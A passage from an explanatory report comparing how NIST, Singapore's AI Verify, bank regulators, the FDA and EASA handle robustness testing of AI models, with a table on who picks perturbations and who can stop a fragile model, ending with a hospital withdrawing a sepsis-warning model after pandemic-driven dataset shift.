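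*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, with separate categories for predictive and generative AI. These classifications cover most of what a threat model needs. The taxonomy also recommends testing defences against adaptive attacks. It contains no benchmark or passing score, so a company can use it to find attacks it has overlooked but not to decide whether its results are good enough.

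Singapore's AI Verify includes testing software. For image classifiers, it adds noise, blur, fog, rain and other corruptions at graded strengths and compares accuracy before and after. For models that take tabular data, it offers a "boundary attack", which searches for the smallest input change that causes an error, using only the model's decisions. Accuracy under this attack means little unless the size of the changes is also reported. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, runs benchmarks and automated attacks on language models.

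AI Verify has no pass mark, and its developers state that a tested system isn't guaranteed to be safe. Two companies that choose the same corruptions at the same strengths can compare their results, which is an advantage over the NIST framework.

### Who can stop a fragile model?

The table compares the regimes on who chooses the perturbations, whether a number is compulsory, who checks the evidence and what follows a failure.

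| Regime | Who picks the perturbations | Required number | Who checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | the bank | none | sufficiently independent experts chosen by the bank | the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model |
| UK banks | the bank | none, but the board sets thresholds | the bank's independent validators | the bank considers restricting the model |
| Canadian banks (2017 text) | the bank | none, but the bank sets a maximum tolerance | independent reviewers, at banks with approved internal models | escalation, and possibly limits on use |
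| FDA | the manufacturer | none in general, but criteria for each device | the FDA, before sale | the FDA can refuse permission to sell |
| EASA | the applicant, for an agreed domain | safety targets for the aircraft, but no robustness score | EASA, before approval | no approval, or a narrower domain |
| NIST framework | the organisation | none | staff who didn't build the system, or outside assessors | the organisation decides |
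| AI Verify | the company, from the toolkit's menu | none | the company or a tester it hires | no set consequence |

The tested organisation chooses most of the perturbations in every regime, as it does under the AI Act, and no regime prescribes a level of robust accuracy or a perturbation budget. The regimes differ mainly in whether someone outside the organisation must agree before the model is used. In medicine and aviation, an authority can reject a test that is too easy. In banking, the validators who can reject such a test work for the bank.

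A bank loses money when a fragile scoring model approves bad loans, so it has good reason to look for that weakness. It loses much less when the model wrongly refuses a good applicant, who may borrow elsewhere or go without. The bank's own validators are therefore a weaker safeguard for applicants than for the bank's capital, which this guidance mainly exists to protect.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how often any of these checks changes a decision. Banks don't publish their validation reports, and US supervisors treat their findings as confidential. There is no well-known case of a regulator refusing or limiting an AI model specifically because it failed a perturbation test.

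The clearest public case of lost robustness changing a deployment involves a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2020 the pandemic changed the mix of patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model began to raise false alarms, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched it off. The committee acted only after the model had failed in use, but it already existed and had the authority to withdraw the model.
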